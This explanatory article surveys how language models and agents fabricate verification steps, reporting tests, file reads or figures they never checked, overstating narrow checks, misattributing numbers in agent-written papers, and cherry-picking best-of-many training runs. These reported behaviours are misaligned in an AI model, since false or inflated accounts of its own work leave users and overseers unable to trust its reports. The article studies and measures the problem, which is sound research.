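# Fabricated verification steps in AI self-checks and evaluations

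## What a verification step is and when it is fabricated

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text, and much of what people now ask it to do involves checking. A programmer asks a model to repair some software and gets back a summary stating that the tests pass. A company has a model grade thousands of customer-service replies and gets a mark for each, with a reason. Such statements may be based on real checks. A verification step is fabricated if there was no check, if the check covered less than the statement implies, or if the statement describes a text or program that differs from the real one.

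### Text, tools and records

Developers train a model on a vast body of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that they then train it further by rewarding good outputs, which can mean outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that are factually correct. The finished model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes how likely each possible next token is given all the text so far, adds one, and repeats. It writes the sentence "I added up the column again and got 412" in the same way, and nothing in the procedure requires it to do the addition before writing that sentence.

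Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, works out that 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answer because it splits the problem into smaller ones and lets the model use earlier lines to compute later ones. A model can also check itself within the chain of thought by writing the sum out a second time and comparing the results, or it can write "let me double-check; yes, that is right" without writing the sum out again.

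A tool call is a model's request to other software, and its result comes from outside the model. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, describes the sequence. The programmer's application sends the model a question and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it, for instance a weather service and the word "Paris". The application, not the model, then runs the code and sends back the output (25 degrees). The model writes its answer using that output. The number 25 therefore comes from the weather service, although the model writes both the request and the answer.

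That number is part of a record, meaning evidence of what happened that the model did not write. Other records include a log of tool calls kept by the surrounding software, a comparison of two versions of a file, and an exit code. An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes, which by convention is zero if the program succeeded.

An agent is a model combined with software that lets it plan and make tool calls repeatedly until a task is done. Coding agents edit files, run commands and then write a report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action, so the report often becomes their main account of what the agent changed and tested.

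Models also serve as evaluators that grade or verify work, often the work of other models. Such a model is usually called an LLM judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical instructions, in which the evaluator receives a question and a response and must write a step-by-step analysis followed by a score from 1 to 10. In other versions, it picks the better of two responses or compares one response with a reference answer. The reasons it writes for its verdict are called its rationale. A model that verifies its own output is doing a self-check.

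### Why a real check and an invented one look alike

An agent's report may contain the line "I checked this and it passes" whether or not a check took place. The model may have written a tool call, received test results from the application showing no failures, and summarized them. Or it may have written the line because such a line usually comes at that point in a report. *The Verification Step Your Agent Pretended to Perform*, an essay on the software blog tianpan.co, argues that what matters is whether the model wrote "verified" or the surrounding software wrote it after running the check. A reader can't tell which happened from a plain text log that doesn't separate the model's text from the software's.

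*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) traces one ordinary way the second history comes about. The agents were supposed to write a tool request, stop, and wait for the result, but some wrote the request and the final answer together. The software running them gave priority to final answers, so it ended the session before any tool had run, and the answer stated the model's prediction of the result. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a related bug report from a working product. The software had set a marker where the model's text should stop so that the tool's real output could be inserted, but the model continued past it and wrote the tool's response itself. OpenAI's o3 model has also invented tool use, including the results.

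Tone also does little to reveal a fabrication. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a working session in which a model produced accurate tables from result files alongside an invented account of what one of the project's scripts did, and presented both with the same confidence. The author caught the invention by noticing inconsistencies and going back to the source documents. A single fabricated figure can be just as hard to spot. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on agents in the earth sciences, describes an answer that put an inland city about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast. The figure was roughly right, but it was not in the data supplied to the agent, and nothing in the answer distinguished it from the figures that were.

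### The definition and its three cases

A verification step is a piece of model output presented as the result of checking an artifact, which can be a text, a program, a solution to a problem, a set of results, or another model's answer. The step can be as short as a tick in a table or as long as a page of reasons.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) gives a workable rule for what counts as a check by an agent with tools. The agent must obtain outside evidence, after the work exists, about whether the work meets at least one of its requirements. Running the tests counts, as does opening the finished file to look for a property it should have, but writing that the result "looks correct" does not. A narrow check counts only for the property it checks. The rule needs to be looser for models without tools, since a model can check a sum by redoing it in writing, without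 outside evidence.

A model fabricates a verification step when it reports a check it did not perform, or when it misstates the artifact it checked or what the check found. Overstating the scope of a check also counts, because the model did not perform part of the check it reported.

**No check took place.** *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) uses as its standard example an agent that reports having read a file when its log shows that it never opened it. The same failure is harder to confirm when the model uses no tools. In a forum post, *Have others observed models claiming verification or rechecking*, a user describes asking a model for the mean of five numbers and getting a wrong answer. Told to recheck, the model replied that it had done so and that the answer was correct. The error came out only when the user demanded the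 working. The model probably never did a second calculation, but the user had no log to consult, and a botched recalculation would have looked much the same.

**The check was narrower than the report.** Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that rebuilt a plug-in and tested its start-up. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, but it used a mock client, a stand-in that imitates the real service, so it never touched the services the plug-in would use in practice. The agent still assured the user that the plug-in should start normally and without hanging. The user tried it at once and it hung. The pass in the log is genuine, so a reader can find the problem only by comparing what the test covered with what the agent reported.

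**The check was real but the report misstates the artifact or the finding.** Another agent in the same collection created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The files existed and the directory listing correctly showed 10 items, so only the reported total was wrong. A report can also attach a true finding to the wrong artifact. One agent reported that a new fix was running properly on the live system, but the healthy result it relied on came from an older version.

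The cases can overlap, and researchers define them slightly differently. Smyth and colleagues use "overclaiming" for a final response that asserts an action, or a degree of completion, which the agent's own context contradicts. They separate it from hallucination, the usual word for a model's false statements, because hallucinations are judged against the input or knowledge of the world, while overclaims are judged against the agent's own tool records. Yang and colleagues use a broader term, "unfaithful reporting", which covers claims that go further than the evidence as well as false claims. It also applies to more than checks, including, for example, a wrong explanation of why a program failed. They caution that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false, which matters for narrow checks. The plug-in might have started, but the report would still have credited the test with more than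 it covered.

### True of the artifact, true of the process

A verification step contains two kinds of claim. One is about the artifact ("line four is correct"), and the other, which may only be implied, is about how the model reached that verdict ("I redid the sum"). Either can be false while the other is true.

In the triangle example, suppose two evaluators must verify the line 25 + 144 = 169. The first evaluator's prompt mentions that a teacher has already given the solution full marks. The evaluator writes that it redid the addition and found the line correct, but it never did the addition and would have approved the line whatever it contained, because of the teacher's marks. Its verdict is correct, but its account of how it reached that verdict is false. The second evaluator does add the numbers, gets 159 by mistake, and writes that the line is wrong because the sum is 159. This evaluator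 reached the wrong verdict but described its check accurately.

The first half of this example has a counterpart in a real model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, adds 36 and 59. It found two paths working in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when asked about its method, it described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one.

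Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* when it reflects what actually produced the answer. A rough test is to replace a step with its opposite. If the answer doesn't change, Barez and colleagues observe, the step was irrelevant to it. Faithful reasoning can still be bad reasoning, and the grading instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguish flawed but genuine reasoning from post-hoc rationalization, in which the model reaches an answer first and then builds an explanation around it. Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is whether an explanation satisfies the person reading it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits that distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). A rationale for a grade can be very plausible and still misdescribe the work or leave out what decided the grade.

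Checking whether a step is true of the artifact takes different evidence from checking whether it is true of the process. For the artifact, one can count the files or redo the sum. For the process, a log will show whether a tool ran, but not whether the result decided the verdict, since a model can make a check, report it accurately and reach its verdict on other grounds. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers mostly infer unfaithfulness from behaviour because the computation inside a model is hard to read directly. For example, they look for a model that argues fluently for "no" when asked whether a river lies south of another place, and just as fluently for "no" when asked whether that place lies south of the river.

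### Slips, and the question of intent

The evaluator that got 159 made a mistake but fabricated nothing. It wrote down the sum it did, quoted the solution's line accurately, and drew the conclusion that its arithmetic supported. Anyone who reads the rationale can redo the addition and find the error. If it had written that line four contains 159, the step would count as fabricated, because it would misreport the solution's contents.

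A mistaken check is sometimes hard to distinguish from a fabricated one. A model that wrongly reports 14 files in a listing may have miscounted them or never counted them at all. If no working survives, the only evidence is the mismatch between the number and the listing, so the definition relies on that mismatch.

The definition leaves intent open for much the same reason. Although "fabricated" suggests lying, a false line about a check can have several origins, and readers cannot tell which from its wording. The blog essay argues that if a scoring system rewards the phrase "verified", training will push a model toward the phrase, since writing it takes less work than doing the check. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned the schoolbook account of addition by imitating explanations people wrote, while learning to do arithmetic by some other route. In the agents Gurram examined,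 part of the cause was the surrounding software, which accepted a final answer before the tool had run; the same model could call its tools far more readily under another interface. Deliberate deception is also possible. A log is enough to establish that no test ran, but establishing deception would take evidence about what the model's computation was aimed at, which a false line alone does not supply.

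## Tables and reported figures that misstate what they describe

### Counting a copy instead of the original

A model that has to keep to a word limit may show that it did so by numbering the words in a table, with the last number as the count. To fill the table, the model has to write every word again, and nothing ensures that the entries match the original. If it leaves out a word, the table gives the word count of the altered sentence instead of the original, even though numbering every word looks like a careful check.

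Suppose, in a constructed example, that the limit is 12 words and the model has written "A quick dog ran past a tall oak and sat down by Ann". The sentence has 13 words. The model's table leaves out the second "a":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | A | quick | dog | ran | past | a | tall | oak | and | sat | down | by | Ann |
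| Model's table | A | quick | dog | ran | past | tall | oak | and | sat | down | by | Ann | |

The model writes under its table that the sentence has 12 words and meets the limit. Someone who reads only the table will find nothing wrong, because every entry occurs in the sentence and the order and numbering are correct. The step still counts as fabricated because it misstates the sentence, even if the omission was an ordinary copying slip. The limit may also have contributed, because having the number 12 in the context could make a table that stops at 12 a more likely continuation, but one table isn't enough evidence to tell.

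When a sentence is copied for a length check, a missing word is more likely to go unnoticed than an extra one. A missing word can let a sentence that is too long pass, and people usually don't recheck a pass, whereas an extra word can make an acceptable sentence look too long, which will probably prompt somebody to look again.

Recomputing the reported value from the artifact with ordinary code exposes the error at once. One line of Python can split the sentence at its spaces and count the 13 pieces. Another can compare those pieces with the table's entries in order. They match through position 5, but at position 6 the sentence has "a" where the table has "tall".

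The code must read the original from the file or message that contains it. If the model retypes the sentence in the code, it may drop the "a" there too, and the program will correctly count 12 words. A log will confirm that the tool ran, but the tool will have counted the copy instead of the original. The same error can occur in any check where the model first restates the material, such as by listing the clauses of a contract or writing out the values of a program's variables without running the program.

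### Models that misstate the value of their own solutions

In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) recomputed the figures that models reported for their own work to find out how often they were wrong. They gave six models 200 optimization problems, 20 from each of ten areas such as shift scheduling, vehicle routing and investment. In one type of problem, a company has to decide which depots to open and which customers each will serve, keeping the total cost down while respecting capacity limits, maximum distances and rules such as a ban on running two particular depots together. The models had no optimization software and had to give their decisions in a single reply.

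The models also stated the value of their solution, such as its total cost. A program ignored that figure and calculated the value from the models' decisions. In the depot problem, it added the fixed cost of every depot the model opened to the cost of serving each customer, which is the customer's demand multiplied by the depot's cost per unit.

| Model | Median error | Largest error | Wrong values (of 200) |
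|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.8% | 104.5% | 20 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 13.7% | 128.9% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.4% | 107.0% | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.6% | 125.9% | 24 |
| o4-mini | 3.8% | 129.3% | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20.9% | 9,999,900% | 34 |

In total, the models gave 150 wrong values in 1,200 attempts, or one in eight. Gemini's largest error comes from a mistake with units. On several investment problems it gave the return on the wrong scale, for example 105.7 where the true figure was 0.1057. Tso and colleagues describe these as percentages written in place of decimals, but 0.1057 is 10.57%, so 105.7 is off by a further factor of ten. In the worst case, the stated value was 100,000 times the true one. An error of that size is easy to spot and may have nothing to do with the underlying arithmetic. The paper gives no exact count of the unit errors, so it is unclear how much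 they contribute to the gap between Gemini's 34 wrong values and the other models' 20 to 26.

That explanation does not apply to the other five models, each of which stated a value that was off by more than 100% at least once. GPT-5.2-pro, for instance, found a correct assignment on one problem but reported 2.3 times its actual value. The smaller o4-mini was wrong slightly more often than the other OpenAI models, but usually by much less. An agent that uses its own figure to decide whether to stop or keep improving may therefore discard a good solution or settle for a bad one.

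A correct figure would not make the solution valid either. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every condition on only 65.0% of the problems. In the bin-packing problems, the most common fault was to put items in bins that were not on the list the models had been given, much like the error with the 13-word sentence. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the rates are out of date, but the case for recalculating a stated value doesn't depend on those rates.

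### Checks that stop at the most prominent condition

A check can also mislead when every figure in it is correct, because the model tested one condition and reported on all of them. Take the claim that a treatment reduced pain and helped older patients more than younger ones. A single sentence in the trial report may confirm that pain fell, but finding out whether older patients benefited more requires comparing two results. A model that checks only the first point will accept the whole claim even if older patients benefited less.

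Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, use the term salient-constraint checking for a shortcut in which a verifier tests only the condition that the evidence addresses most directly, and accepts the claim if that condition holds. A strict verifier accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every condition in it.

Most tests of claim-checking can't distinguish the two procedures. Their designers usually create false claims by changing one conspicuous element, such as a number or the direction of a trend, and both procedures catch that. Liu and colleagues therefore built false claims whose most prominent condition was true. Starting from a true claim, they drew five facts directly from the evidence, combined these into three relationships, and combined those into three conclusions. They then made one relationship or conclusion false, for example by overgeneralizing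 it, and rewrote the claim to match without changing the five facts. After people removed the ambiguous cases, about 200 such claims remained for each type of evidence (clinical-trial reports, scientific tables and charts).

All eight commercial models in the main comparison rejected fewer of these claims than of the ordinary false ones, on all three kinds of evidence. The smallest drop was 2 percentage points, for GPT-5.4 on tables (93.0% to 91.0%). The largest was 26.7 points, for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts (87.3% to 60.6%). The Claude models mostly held up well, but this may be more because they tend to reject claims than because they check them carefully. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted only 52.6% of the true claims about charts.

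In a further experiment, giving the models the relevant facts brought no consistent improvement. Adding the intermediate relationships helped somewhat, and adding the conclusions as well brought them close to a perfect score on trial reports and tables. Much of the trouble therefore lay in combining facts the models already had, so they may not have simply ignored the other conditions. A model that wrongly accepts the claim about older patients may have compared the age groups badly or skipped the comparison.

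The models' written reasoning somewhat supports the less charitable reading. Liu and colleagues had another model score, from 0 to 100, how thoroughly each piece of reasoning about the trial reports covered the claim's conditions. Gemini 3.0 Flash's reasoning averaged 91.4 when the model correctly rejected one of the specially built claims and 65.1 when it wrongly accepted one. The low-scoring reasoning tended to stop at the prominent condition.

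One remedy is a checking table, which makes the model list every condition and check each in turn. Liu and colleagues tried this approach on Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling it to split a claim into parts and accept it only if the evidence supported them all. The model rejected more false claims but also more true ones, and it still caught fewer of the specially built false claims than of the ordinary kind. The instruction made the model stricter without making it much better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. A row for every condition therefore shows only that the model mentioned each condition, not that it tested them.

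The same paper includes a small test of self-checks. GPT-4o-mini, a small and already old model, answered 200 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 200 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then verified its own answers. A stronger model judged whether each verdict was right and, when GPT-4o-mini rejected an answer, whether it had found the actual error. With no special instructions, GPT-4o-mini identified the real mistake in about a quarter of its correct rejections (25.3% on GPQA and 25.6% on AIME). These figures rose to 27.3% and 29.0% when it was told to check every condition, and fell to 20.6% and 22.6% when it was told to accept anything it could not contradict.

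Liu and colleagues take the matching order of the three instructions as a sign that the shortcut carries over to self-checks, but the evidence for this is thin. Nobody designed these wrong answers so that their most prominent step would be correct, and many other weaknesses could produce the same order. The test does show that in roughly three cases out of four, the model correctly rejects its answer but misidentifies what is wrong with it.

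### Invented and misplaced numbers in research papers

Agents now run experiments and write papers about them, and a single paper may contain well over a hundred reported figures. An unsupported figure may be fabricated, meaning that nobody ever produced the number, or misattributed, meaning that the number is real but belongs to another experiment, metric or run. Misattribution is the same error as in the 13-word table, on a larger scale. The agent has the right value somewhere in its files but reports a different one in the paper.

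An early and much-quoted figure combines invented results with invalid experiments. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, assembled 201 machine-learning research tasks from conference workshops and reported that coding agents produced "fabricated or invalidated experimental results" in about 80% of cases. They observed that the invented results tended to appear after the agent's code had failed to run. But the experimental stage covered only ten tasks, and the agent, Claude Code, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. The figure is good evidence that the problem was common in early 2025, but it gives little indication of how much of it was invention.

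*Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark that gives an agent a scientific paper and asks it to write a follow-up. Its 15 open problems come from 10 scientists in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Nine agents attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. Only 21 passed the integrity checks of the judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The release includes each agent's working directory with its code, logs and result files, so outsiders can look for the source of any number in the papers.

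*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the judge's individual findings. The criteria that failed most often compared the paper with the work behind it. The method in the paper did not match the code in 52% of the judge's findings on that point, and reported numbers failed the traceability criterion in 38%. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Outright cheating, such as typing a desired result into the program, appeared in about 1% of the relevant findings, as far as the judge could tell.

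GPT-6 Astra's papers never failed on the match between paper and code. GPT-5.6 Sol's failed in 16% of findings, Claude Opus 5.5's in 28%, and the other six agents' in 56% to 84%. Since the judge (GPT-6 Astra) and the two best agents come from OpenAI, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It also ranked OpenAI's agents first, but it passed 12 of the 30 papers where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so the number that pass depends a good deal on the grader.

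Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand to separate fabrication from misattribution. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could also search the other files. The annotator decided whether a result supported the number as the paper described it, whether the value appeared in the files only as something else, or whether it was missing. Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the remaining 211, the annotators traced 158 to the right source, found 47 only in the wrong place, and could not find 6 anywhere.

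Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were somewhere in the agent's own files. The share falls to 81% after correcting for how the sample was drawn. One agent mislabeled a standard deviation, which measures spread, as the error itself. Another credited its new method with an accuracy score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline, the simpler method it was trying to beat. In another case, an agent reported the result of a single run as the average of three. The six numbers missing from the files may not have been invented either, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from earlier literature.

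Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure in this benchmark is misattribution. That is plausible, but another of their results makes the 81% figure weaker evidence than it looks. They shifted the last digit of genuine numbers by seven, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590, and searched the files for the altered values. About 88% still matched something. The agents' files contain so many figures that an invented number would very likely match one too, and the annotators would then have labelled it as coming from the wrong place. An agent that invented all its unsupported numbers could therefore have produced much the same split.

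Some matches are hard to put down to chance, such as when a score reported for the new method turns up as the same score for the baseline. Chance is a more plausible explanation when a reported "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matches only a line recording that some step took 1.57 seconds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found only a few matches of that unrelated sort, so many of the misplaced numbers were probably real misattributions. Still, 81% is closer to an upper limit on misattribution than to a measurement of it. The sample is small and comes from one benchmark, and both annotators belonged to the research team, although they agreed on 93.8% of the 48 numbers that both labelled.

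The simplest automatic check is to search the agent's files for the reported value, but this often fails because the files contain so many numbers. In the hand-labelled samples, such a search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting. Claude Opus 5.5 did better, but it still accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers as properly supported when given the same closest matches as the annotators.

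Judges may also take something like the salient-condition shortcut when they grade whole papers. The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed contained about 147 numbers each, but the instructions for the judge, GPT-6 Astra, led it to examine two or three points about where each paper's numbers came from. Astra gave Claude Opus 5.5's papers nearly the same integrity scores as GPT-5.6 Sol's, although a program that matches numbers to their sources by the surrounding words could confirm only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, against 63% of Sol's. The program misses many genuine matches, so 14% is a minimum. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reported its headline results correctly and was less careful with the rest, but they say this hypothesis needs testing on a separate sample.

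If misattribution is as common as they think, much of the remedy is to have the agent's software insert each value into the paper directly from the result file, under a descriptive label, so that the model never retypes it. This would do little against an agent that makes up results after its code has crashed.

### Real results chosen from many attempts

A reported number can mislead even when it comes from the run that the paper describes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI's test of whether agents can discover a new machine-learning technique. The agents had to improve the later stages of a model's training. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither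 of which had seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments.

According to Owen and Bye (2026), in a summary published under the same title, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. That figure falls to 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training and excluding improvements outside the task. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

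The agents' write-ups made their results look better than they were. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Scores vary by chance between runs, so this makes even a useless method look good. If the scores of a worthless change have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. The transcripts indicate that both models recognized the problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol's omitted them.

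Both write-ups also described their methods at length, although the methods had little effect. They barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, scored highest with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, and didn't mention SDPO either. Owen and Bye leave open whether the repeated runs reflect deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, and say that the write-ups were not directly untrue.

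The scores in these write-ups existed and belonged to the runs the agents had submitted, so the write-ups fit neither fabrication nor misattribution. But they gave the false impression that the scores measured only the method, when they partly reflected luck. Recomputing the score from the chosen run would only confirm it. The reviewers also needed the other runs, and in this case they had the transcripts.

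Outsiders often lack the records they need to trace a reported figure to the run that produced it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Of these, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the seeds (the starting values that fix a program's random choices) or execution records needed to reproduce a run. With code alone, a reader can try the method again but can't tell which run produced a reported number or how many other runs the agent discarded.

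## Execution traces written without running the program

A model can also report the output of a program that never ran. Without tools, it reads the code, writes an execution trace listing the value of each variable after each step, and states what the program would print. A line such as "after the third pass, total = 8" is the model's prediction of what a computer would have recorded, though it looks like a log entry. Writing such a trace is ordinary reasoning, provided the model doesn't claim that an interpreter (the software that runs the code) produced the values.

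*Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons to trace a program without running it. Files or outside services may be missing, a large project may take a lot of work to set up, and the code may be unsafe to run. The written trace then replaces a test, so the check is only as reliable as the trace.

### A loop that never starts

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, describe a trace in which Claude 4 Sonnet misread the line `for i in range(-11, 0, -1)`. In Python, `range` takes a starting value, a stopping value and a step. With a step of −1, it counts down while the value is greater than the stopping value. Since −11 is already less than 0, `range` produces no values and the loop body never runs. Claude took it to produce −11, −10 and so on up to −1, which is what a step of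 +1 would do.

A small constructed program shows the effect:

```python
total = 0
for i in range(-11, 0, -1):
    total = total + i
print(total)
```

The program prints 0, and a correct trace would have no rows. A trace based on Claude's misreading would start with i = −11 and total = −11, continue with i = −10 and total = −21, and report −66 after eleven passes. Every addition would be correct, so someone who checks each row against the one before would find nothing wrong, as with the table that left a word out of a 13-word sentence.

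Loops that do nothing are rare in ordinary code, so eleven passes may have been the more likely continuation. Gu, Li and Jain (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, found a related weakness in older models. They collected faulty model-written programs that passed weak tests. When they asked models what these programs would do, the models often gave the result that a correct program would produce. This is a serious problem for self-checks, because a model that traces what it meant to write will not find where the code does something else.

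### Nine kinds of error

Abdollahi and colleagues studied what goes wrong in such traces and how often. They used 427 Python programs from two public collections, 164 mostly short ones from HumanEval+ and 263 of medium or high difficulty from LiveCodeBench. Each program got 12 inputs, of which five were ordinary, five were at the limits of what the program accepts (an empty string, for instance), and two were invalid, so that the right answer was to recognize the error. Four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) traced every case, and the researchers compared the 20,496 predictions with real runs.

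The models succeeded on 85% to 98% of predictions, depending on the model, the collection and the kind of input. About one in twelve predictions failed (1,716), and inputs at the limits caused nearly twice as many failures as ordinary ones.

The researchers then read the failed traces and sorted the errors into nine categories. The counts combine all four models and exclude the invalid inputs.

| Category | Example | Failures |
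|---|---|---|
| Computation | Gemini worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 | 670 |
| Indexing | Claude took `range(-11, 0, -1)` to produce eleven values | 127 |
| Misreported output | Gemini correctly reached "aaayyyaba", then gave "aaayyyaab" as the output | 116 |
| Skipped statements | Gemini left out updates to a value inside a loop | 113 |
| Unverified facts or logic | Claude treated 2,639 as prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 | 99 |
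| Misread input | A model misreads a string or mistakes its length | 97 |
| Control flow | Gemini recorded two unequal elements as equal, so a condition came out true | 89 |
| Built-in functions | Claude gave a wrong value for an MD5 hash, a code that Python computes from a text | 55 |
| Hallucination | Claude invented large numbers late in a list; Gemini invented a "Time Limit Exceeded" error | 34 |

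Outright hallucination accounts for 34 of 1,400 classified failures (2.4%), and computation errors account for nearly half. Most of the false traces came from the kind of slips people make when doing long sums by hand. These traces can still mislead, because the model carries a wrong sum forward without comment.

Some of the other categories come closer to fabrication. In these, the model misreads the input, skips statements or reports a different output from the one it reached, so it misstates either the program's run or its own result. Together with the hallucinations, these make up 360 failures, about a quarter of the total. The labels don't show whether a model skipped a statement by accident or wrote down a plausible result to save work. In the hallucination example, Claude calculated part of the list accurately, up to position 28, and then filled in large numbers without calculating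 them, which is easier to recognize as invention.

One problem with these figures is that the paper names OpenAI's model inconsistently. The setup lists o4-mini, the results refer to GPT-4o and GPT-o4, and a later table lists GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o and o4-mini are different models, so it is unclear which one had the best scores on ordinary inputs, although the setup suggests o4-mini.

The researchers annotated only traces with a wrong outcome. A trace can contain a false step and still end with the right output, for example when the program never uses the wrong value again. The nine categories therefore describe only failed traces and give no estimate of how many traces contain an error.

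In a small experiment in *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had the model deepseek-chat trace 135 short programs. They compared the individual claims in its reasoning with real runs, whether or not the final answer was right. None of the 337 claims about the programs' fixed structure was wrong. Of the claims about what happened in a particular run, such as how often a loop repeated, 3.0% of 234 were wrong in one collection and 0.4% of 686 in the other. Several of the wrong claims appeared in traces with a correct final answer, so false steps behind correct outputs occur on short programs but seem to be uncommon.

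### How slips compound

Even a 1% error rate per step can make a trace likely to contain a mistake, because a trace may have hundreds of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets *t* steps in a row right with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. At 99% accuracy per step, a trace of 100 steps is entirely correct with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

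In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the length at which a trace's chance of being correct falls to a chosen level *s*, which is ln(*s*) / ln(*p*). For an even chance, a model with 99% per-step accuracy can manage about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy about 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a trace roughly ten times as long, so an improvement that is barely noticeable on short programs can make a large difference on long ones.

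The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words with a number for each, then naming one word at a time and asking for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best model was more likely than not to have made an error by step 15. Accuracy per step also dropped as the task went on. The models' own earlier mistakes were part of the cause, since planting more wrong totals in the earlier conversation made later mistakes more likely.

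Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single reply, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432. The task needed only lookup and addition, so these numbers don't transfer directly to programs. But both models are old by late 2026, and their results make the 37% figure a poor estimate for current models. The figure illustrates how errors accumulate at an accuracy that the best models have probably exceeded on steps this simple.

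### Longer programs and newer models

In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on harder material. They built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs and turned off all tools. In each case, a model had to predict the program's output for two inputs, one with a short run and one with a longer run. For the longer run, it also had to predict the values of chosen variables at a point inside a loop and again just after the loop. The table gives the share of correct answers with reasoning switched on.

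| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 74.8% over the four tasks when it reasoned in writing and about 25% when its reasoning was set to the minimum. Sol is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, and GPT-6 Astra might do better.

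Chen and colleagues warn against attributing the drop from short to long runs to compounding errors, although it fits that explanation. The longer inputs also changed the numbers involved and the paths through the program, and the questions about variables required a different answer format. After adjusting for several of these differences, the researchers found no clear sign that the total amount of data a program handles over its run makes errors more likely. Programs that looked more complex because they had more branches did not consistently cause more errors either, and in the earlier experiment by Abdollahi and colleagues, the programs the models got wrong had fewer branches on average than the ones they got right.

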